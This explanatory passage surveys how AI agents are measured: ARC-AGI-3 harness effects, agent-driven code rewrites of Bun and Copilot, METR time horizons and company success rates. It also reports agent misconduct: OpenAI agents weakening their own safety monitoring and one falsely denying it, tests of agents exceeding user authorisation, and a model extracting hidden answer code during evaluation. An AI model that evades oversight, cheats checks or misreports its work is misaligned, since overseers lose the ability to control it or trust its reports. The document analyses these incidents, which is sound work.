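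For a similar reason, a model that reviews its own answer without new information may do no better than before. Chen and colleagues conclude from the literature that such self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it was asked to review its answers. Developers have since trained models to recheck their work while reasoning, so the newest ones may do better. But a failed test or a compiler error still gives a model information that rereading its answer can't.

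### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games that Fox and colleagues used to test memory, can depend heavily on the harness. The player receives no instructions and must explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds and plan a solution. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline in its scoring formula is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished a level.

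ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on a set of unpublished games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the record when it grows long.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
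|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

OpenAI advertises the 99.9%. At the same effort setting, "max", the harness made a difference of 36 points. The gap is even wider with no reasoning. There should be little private reasoning to preserve in that case, so much of the gain probably comes from keeping more of the past conversation. The better harness was also cheaper at every effort level, presumably because the model didn't have to work out each game repeatedly.

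OpenAI had argued against the standard harness five weeks before it released Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving a record of its past moves without the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and old messages compacted instead of dropped, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI trains its models with both settings and uses them in its products, so it argues that a test without them doesn't measure the models as customers use them.

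ARC Prize replied that using one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation adds that the standard harness supplies everything needed to solve the games, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve them under those conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also treats the standard result as the one the benchmark supports.

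The higher score is more useful for someone deciding whether to use Astra, because it reflects how the product works. The lower score better shows what the model can do with only its own notes, and it is still eight times the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored under the official conditions in July. A good harness couldn't make up for the weaker model, since GPT-5.6 Sol earned well under half of the available score even with both settings on.

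With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The testers were members of the public whom ARC Prize paid to play about nine games in a 90-minute session, so a practised player with more time and a notebook might do much better.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its *Results* page lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November. The page omits the harness's name, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95%, matches the Provider Adapter result. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the leading models. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules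 and definite goals, unlike most real work.

### Two large software rewrites

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord. Programmers have long considered it a mistake to rewrite a large working program from scratch, and the article quotes a well-known essay from 2000 that called it the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. Two of the listed projects have unusually detailed public accounts.

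In May 2026, Sumner had agents translate the whole of Bun, the program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had 535,496 lines and suffered from crashes and memory leaks, many of them caused by mistakes that Rust's compiler rejects. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 and works for its developer, Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result looking good.

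He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a guide. Other agents then traced how each part of the program used memory. Before starting on all 1,448 files, he tried the method on three. For each file, one agent translated, two reviewed and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong.

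Within two minutes of the start of the full run, some of the agents, which were all sharing one folder, used commands that set aside or discarded every unsaved change in it, including other agents' work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies of the project, with 16 in each. At their fastest, they wrote 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet. Later workflows fixed the compiler errors and then the failing tests. When the reviewers let through workarounds that agents had justified with long comments, Sumner added a rule to reject any code that needed such a comment.

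The existing tests made the project possible. They were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both the old and new versions. On Linux they made 1.39 million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms. He personally confirmed that the tests were really running. He also read much of the new code alongside the original, and when he found a fault, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of the code. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work.

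Even with so many tests, 19 known faults got through, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line was inside a check meant only for development, so Rust removed it from the finished program and a feature stopped working for some users.

The 11 days also don't include the work needed before a public release. Lockwood (2026) notes in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Bun still had no full release on 27 July, more than ten weeks after the merge. In the 18 days before that, open code changes from the project's bot had grown from 1,277 to 2,475. Agents were evidently proposing changes faster than the project could deal with them. However, Anthropic had used the new version in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased version of Bun in his copy.

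GitHub took a more gradual approach when it used its Copilot assistant to move Copilot's own runtime, the harness that runs sessions, tools and model calls, to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports that the result was 800,000 lines of Rust in production. The work took about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in tokens. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the migration took 128 sets of changes, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. Old and new code had to work side by side, so the team could find a fault in a small part of the program before moving on to the next.

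GitHub's publicity credited the port to "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense. Toub led the port, but colleagues built the connections to other software and reviewed the work. No one read all the new code, which would have taken 2,000 hours, or about a working year, at 400 lines an hour.

Rewriting a program suits agents unusually well because the old program already defines the right behaviour. If the user with the ordering program instead wanted a new one designed around how the warehouse really works, there would be no existing program to check it against, and people would have to decide what the tests should require.

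### The search for a new enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. If all the agents ran the whole time, that is about 20,000 agent-hours. This work is easy to divide because each agent can search part of a database without waiting for the others, and one agent's mistake needn't spoil the others' work.

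Anyone with the sequences can easily confirm that they exist and compare them with known enzyme families. But only laboratory experiments can show what the enzymes do, and CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that their function was still unknown in early October.

Novelty is harder to establish, because a public database doesn't contain other people's unpublished work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the system was "essentially the same finding" as one the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude but not yet published. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude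 on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

Two groups may have reached the same result separately, which happens often in science. The announcement is good evidence that hundreds of agents can carry out a large search, but weaker evidence that the agents themselves identified what to look for, because the public accounts disagree about how much people directed them.

### Agents that go beyond their instructions

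The persistence that helps an agent get past an obstacle can also lead it past a limit set on purpose. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later, the company described two more recent cases. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reports that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

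The failure rate can't be calculated from these nineteen cases because the total number of runs is unknown. OpenAI has also built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond what the user authorised. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and that GPT-6 Astra did substantially better. The test is designed to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower.

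Success rates can include runs like these, because an agent that switches off a monitor and then completes its task passes any test that checks only the result. If the agent also misreports what it did, its summary won't reveal the problem. A developer needs a log that the agent can't edit, and limits that the harness enforces regardless of the model's output.

The successful projects also came to rely on enforced limits. In the Salesforce project, workers sometimes stopped while a job they were watching was still running. A written rule wasn't enough to prevent this, so the harness began blocking those workers from stopping. Sumner found that running Bun's heaviest tests needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system restrict memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

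## Measuring the length of task a model can finish

Sumner estimates that the Bun rewrite would have taken three engineers a year. But one success doesn't show how often agents would succeed at other jobs of that size. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimates success rates by giving people and agents the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of finishing, measured by how long the task takes people.

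### Timing people, then testing models

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from choices that take a person a second to projects that take more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first pays people to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, whereas an ordinary average would give five. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

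The model then attempts each task six to eight times in a harness, with limits on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for cheating before METR accepts the results. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task:

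P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length, *H* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the exponent is zero, so the probability is one half. Fitting software finds the values of *H* and *b* that best match the model's passes and failures. Each task in a family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

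Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. For a one-hour task, log₂ 16 − log₂ 1 is 4, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + *e*^−2.4), or 92%. At the 80% horizon, the chance of success is 0.8, so 0.6 × log₂(16/*t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Then log₂(16/*t*) is 2.31, and *t* is about 3.2 hours.

| Task length | Chance of success (*H* = 16 hours, *b* = 0.6) |
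|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

The shape of the curve is an assumption. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares it with exponential decay, in which each extra hour of human work carries the same risk of failure, much like each step in the earlier formula for a chain of steps. With that curve, the 80% horizon in the example would be 5.2 hours instead of 3.2. On Project Euler's mathematics problems, the two curves produced similar rankings of the models and horizons of similar magnitude.

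Very high reliability is much harder to measure. The example curve gives a 99% horizon of just under five minutes, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length to measure them. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

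### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

By then the suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. In May, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

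Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR published results from new, harder tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also added more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at those that require judgement than at coding.

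The time horizon grew from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 27 hours in November, 20 months later. That is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time. At the faster rate, the horizon would have reached 47 hours.

Uncertainty about the starting point accounts for some of the difference. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, which by itself gives a doubling time between 3.5 and 5.1 months. The doubling time also depends on the later model's date. If the model with the 27-hour horizon came out in September, for example, the same growth took 18 months and the doubling time is 3.8 months. A fitted trend also uses all the models in between instead of just two.

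The two horizons also come from different suites, and changing the suite can change a model's horizon substantially. When METR enlarged its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4's fell by 57%. The doubling time also changed.

| Suite | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
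| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Not comparable with the rows above | About 110 days | 10 times |

Progress has clearly been faster since 2024 than before, but the table doesn't show whether it sped up or slowed down during 2026. *METR time horizons*, a post about the January revision, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute spending. The November figure doesn't clearly show a slowdown yet.

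In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher says that her median forecast at the start of the year was a best horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. She decided this was too low after Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her original median forecast, although she made it for the old suite and the new tasks are harder.

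If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in about September 2027. METR's original extrapolation gave 2030. But METR warns against reading much into horizons of months or years. All of its original tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take a person months involve other people. METR has no tasks in which a person gives feedback along the way, so it is undefined whether a three-year horizon means that a model could work for three years with a manager or without one.

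### What a horizon of 27 hours means

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go. A long run also doesn't imply a long horizon. The Salesforce agent ran for ten days, but it spent much of that time waiting for experiments, and it had a person to consult.

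Many short tasks don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. The search by 950 Claude agents for a new enzyme system is therefore poor evidence that Claude can finish long tasks, even though it took 20,000 agent-hours.

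The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of all sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. So if an agent fails a task, running it again will help less often than one would expect from the 50% rate.

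The horizon doesn't measure the share of a job a model can do. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated either. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out. To convert a horizon into time saved, METR would have to measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the output.

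### The people METR timed

The people METR timed were skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally received the same instructions and tools as the agents and knew little or nothing about the project beforehand.

METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on the same code for years would be faster, because they would know where the fault was likely to be. If they worked four times as fast as a newcomer, a 27-hour task would take them less than seven hours. The best engineers would also be faster than METR's contractors, even on unfamiliar code.

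A model that succeeds at half of the 27-hour tasks has not matched what an expert can do in three or four days on their own project, but it may still be very useful to a company that would otherwise hire a contractor.

METR also discards people's failed attempts when calculating a task's length, but counts the model's failures against it. Some of the people failed too, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean the model succeeds half as often as a typical person. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. It could instead treat an attempt abandoned after ten hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that, which would raise the estimated lengths.

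Human times are scarcest for the longest tasks. In the January suite, METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 had estimated times, so the measurements of the strongest models depended largely on estimates.

### How far the figures can move

METR's published intervals are wide. Its estimate for Opus 4.5 is 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. Intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about double it. If that also held for the 27-hour estimate, the range would be roughly 14 to 54 hours. A 20% difference between two models is therefore very weak evidence that one can finish longer tasks than the other.

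METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) tested how much the results depended on METR's own choices. The largest uncertainty came from which tasks were in the suite. *How to game the METR plot* had similarly criticised the first suite for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the leading models passed through in 2025. A developer that trained heavily on the few subjects those tasks covered could raise its model's horizon, even by accident.

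METR tested a version of this worry by removing the tasks that anyone can read online, about 15% of the suite. Most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon, since the model had done extremely well on a handful of public tasks about making programs run better. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the model is good at similar tasks elsewhere.

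Horizon estimates also depend on which curve is fitted to the results. Reasonable alternatives to the standard curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The standard curve can also make a model that fails more easy tasks appear to have a longer 50% horizon, because those failures flatten the curve and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon rose as expected, almost doubling to more than two hours.

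METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks listed as longest are especially likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to be listed among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

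*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) is a reanalysis that carries the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours could be 7 or 37 hours. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

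The doubling time is more stable because it depends only on ratios. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon is half as long, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that affects long tasks differently from short ones does change the doubling time. Suppose METR's estimates are correct for one-hour tasks but twice the true length for 16-hour tasks. An apparent growth in horizon from 1 hour to 16 is then really growth from 1 hour to 8, which is three doublings instead of four, so the doubling time is a third longer than estimated.

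ErnestScribbler identifies one error of this kind that the available data can't test. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them faster than the people timed on the easier tasks would have. The reanalysis also uses METR's existing tasks, so it doesn't cover the effect of choosing different ones. METR's change to the task suite in January shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 20%.

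Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal progress. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, estimated how hard each task was for the models, and compared that with how long it takes people. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

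They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, the pattern almost matched METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good record of progress even where its hours are wrong. But tasks beyond 30 hours could include another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect it.

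### The objection that the tasks are too tidy

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting METR's chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much office work. Critics object that the tasks have little in common with most jobs. A typical METR task comes with complete instructions, requires no cooperation with other people, and ends when a program marks the result right or wrong. In an office, the person who asked for the work may not know exactly what they want, and a colleague may change the data halfway through.

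*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the need for automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks, which make models look much more capable than they are at real work. Naam compared METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general capabilities index, which adds uncertainty, but only a very large error in that step would remove the gap.

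METR accepts much of the objection. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work, and in its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later research, agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be too untidy for a project to accept. METR adds that any task a program can score can also be used for reinforcement learning, so developers have probably trained their models on many similar tasks.

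METR defends the growth rate. Its absolute figures could be too high and its doubling time still right, but only if messy work always reduces the horizon by the same factor. Naam argues that this factor is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months at one company can't settle whether it is, but for anyone using the chart to forecast when AI will do most office work, the answer matters more than whether the current horizon is 14 hours or 54.

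The horizon can also understate what agents can do when a task is unusually well specified. The METR researcher mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler. The results were imperfect, but each job would take a person weeks or months. Bun's rewrite was a similar job, guided by more than a million automatic checks. These tasks are even tidier than METR's own, so they support the critics' point that agents do much better with clear instructions and good tests.

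### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains* (July 2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, with data that were often less reliable. Horizons had grown exponentially in these fields too, but from very different levels. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while those for vision-based computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. METR's January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software.

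Models have become much better at operating a computer since then, but the gap hasn't closed. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 completed less than a quarter of the workflows that take people under 45 minutes, so its 50% horizon there was probably below 45 minutes. The slightly older Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks, at least 16 times as long, although OSWorld 2.0 has a strict standard for completion.

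In some fields, the length of a task hardly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR found only a weak relationship for questions about videos, where a question about a long film may need only one clear frame. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price was unrelated to the models' success rate, even though higher-priced jobs presumably take longer. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time a task takes a human poorly predicts model success across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

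A horizon means little in a field where success depends only weakly on task length. With a slope of 0.6, raising a model's success rate from 50% to 52.5% on tasks of a given length lengthens its horizon by about 12%, but with a slope of 0.1, the same improvement doubles it.

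## How models do on real professional work

METR writes its tasks to test models, whereas employers give agents work they want done. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often agents finish the jobs that the company's own researchers give them.

### Jobs that OpenAI's researchers delegate

In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

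Success depended even more on the kind of work than on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. One likely reason is that a faulty training run leaves familiar signs in its logs, such as a sudden jump in the error rate. Serving code has to divide thousands of requests among many processors, and some faults appear only under heavy load.

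Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, counts the other 75% of inference tasks as failures. This is probably too harsh, because the 25% covers only success without human help. The rest should include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it. *Research acceleration*, an earlier OpenAI report (September 2026), found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents completed at least 70% of these tasks with help, twice the rate without it.

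In the September report, OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the later figures, agents finish only a third of tasks of up to a day without help, which suggests that the intern will need help with most tasks that take several days.

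Researchers still use the agents heavily. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computation a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that an agent can be very useful even if it fails half of its longer tasks.

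### How OpenAI judged success

For the September report, an agent examined each session for evidence of the outcome and judged whether the task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed; nobody timed people doing them. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and did not plot any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November comparison uses an updated method, so some details may differ, and figures from the two reports don't form a single trend.

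Leaving out the uncertain cases could change the result greatly. Suppose the outcome is clear for 50 of 100 tasks, and agents succeeded at 23 of those 50. The published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 73%, depending on the other 50 tasks. Open-ended tasks are the hardest to judge and probably the hardest for agents, so the published rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

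OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, which could also explain the rise since March. Suppose agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks in both March and October. If researchers assigned only inference coding in March, but 39% monitoring and 61% inference coding in October, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

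The mix of tasks did change, though it can't have changed that much. The September report sorted agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which is modelled on O*NET, the US database of jobs and their tasks. Output grew in every category between January and August, and OpenAI singled out two categories for their growth, one of which was monitoring runs. More monitoring would have raised the success rate, but researchers also delegated more high-level work, which would have lowered it. To remove the effect of the changing mix, OpenAI could calculate October's success rate for each kind of task, then average the rates using March's mix.

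### Figures from Google and Anthropic

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components of the work are becoming automated and people remain involved. Google also published internal success rates with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam compared data from Google and OpenAI with METR's chart, and the resulting ratios imply an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes at Google and twelve at OpenAI.

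Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so the two percentages can't be used to compare how much work each company's agents do. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of their work and agents finished 46% of that half, the agents would have done 23% of the total, about the same as Anthropic's figure.

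### Work that someone else has to accept

A classifier may count a task as successful even when the person who needs the work would send it back. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a stricter test, in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general capabilities index.

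Employers need more from staff than a good average, and most offices would not keep someone for long who finished fewer than half of their half-day tasks without help. A model that falls short of this standard can still be useful, because an employer can run several copies of an agent at once and discard the work they get wrong.

In software, the person responsible for a project's code, called the maintainer, usually decides whether to accept a change. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them into the project. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model.

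A maintainer can have good reason to reject code that passes every test. Suppose a company's ordering program rounds discounts the wrong way, so the total for an order of 300 items is off by a few cents. An agent could add a special case for large orders, and the test for that order would pass. The maintainer would reject the change because invoices and refunds would still be wrong, and the next programmer would have to work out why large orders are treated differently. A maintainer might also reject a change that duplicates an existing function, rewrites unrelated files, or depends on outside software that someone must then keep up to date.

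Tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to specify, while a maintainer may have to work with the code for years. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, sometimes because they don't want the feature. The 49.1% would be easier to interpret alongside a rate for experienced human contributors.

Faults in the newest models' work are also becoming harder to describe. Mollick (2026), who tried the model before its release, considers it "almost" an artificial general intelligence in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines this as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still finds important areas where the model falls well behind people, but simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main reasons. If he is right, checking the work will take more expertise than it used to. He notes that his definition leaves out most actual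 jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

The most capable model may not be noticeably better for much everyday work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for ordinary purposes, and recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. These are two users' impressions, but both men test new models regularly.

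### Law, finance and other professions

The research firm SemiAnalysis has a benchmark that tests models in eleven fields, including law, finance, biology, materials science and chip design. Fourteen specialised companies helped to write its 206 tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out on 2 November.

SemiAnalysis expects most of the early revenue from AI to come from a few fields in which companies can profit from the strongest models, so it chose those fields and left out government, real estate and insurance. Its 12% therefore doesn't estimate how models would do in an average office. The figure also combines very different professions, so a lawyer can't tell from it how often a model drafts a sound contract.

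Comparing models' work with people's can give a very different impression from grading it against a list of requirements. For GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations compared models' work with that of other professionals, without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the human's in just under half of cases. A model's report can match a typical professional's and still fail a demanding list of requirements, as the professional's might too.

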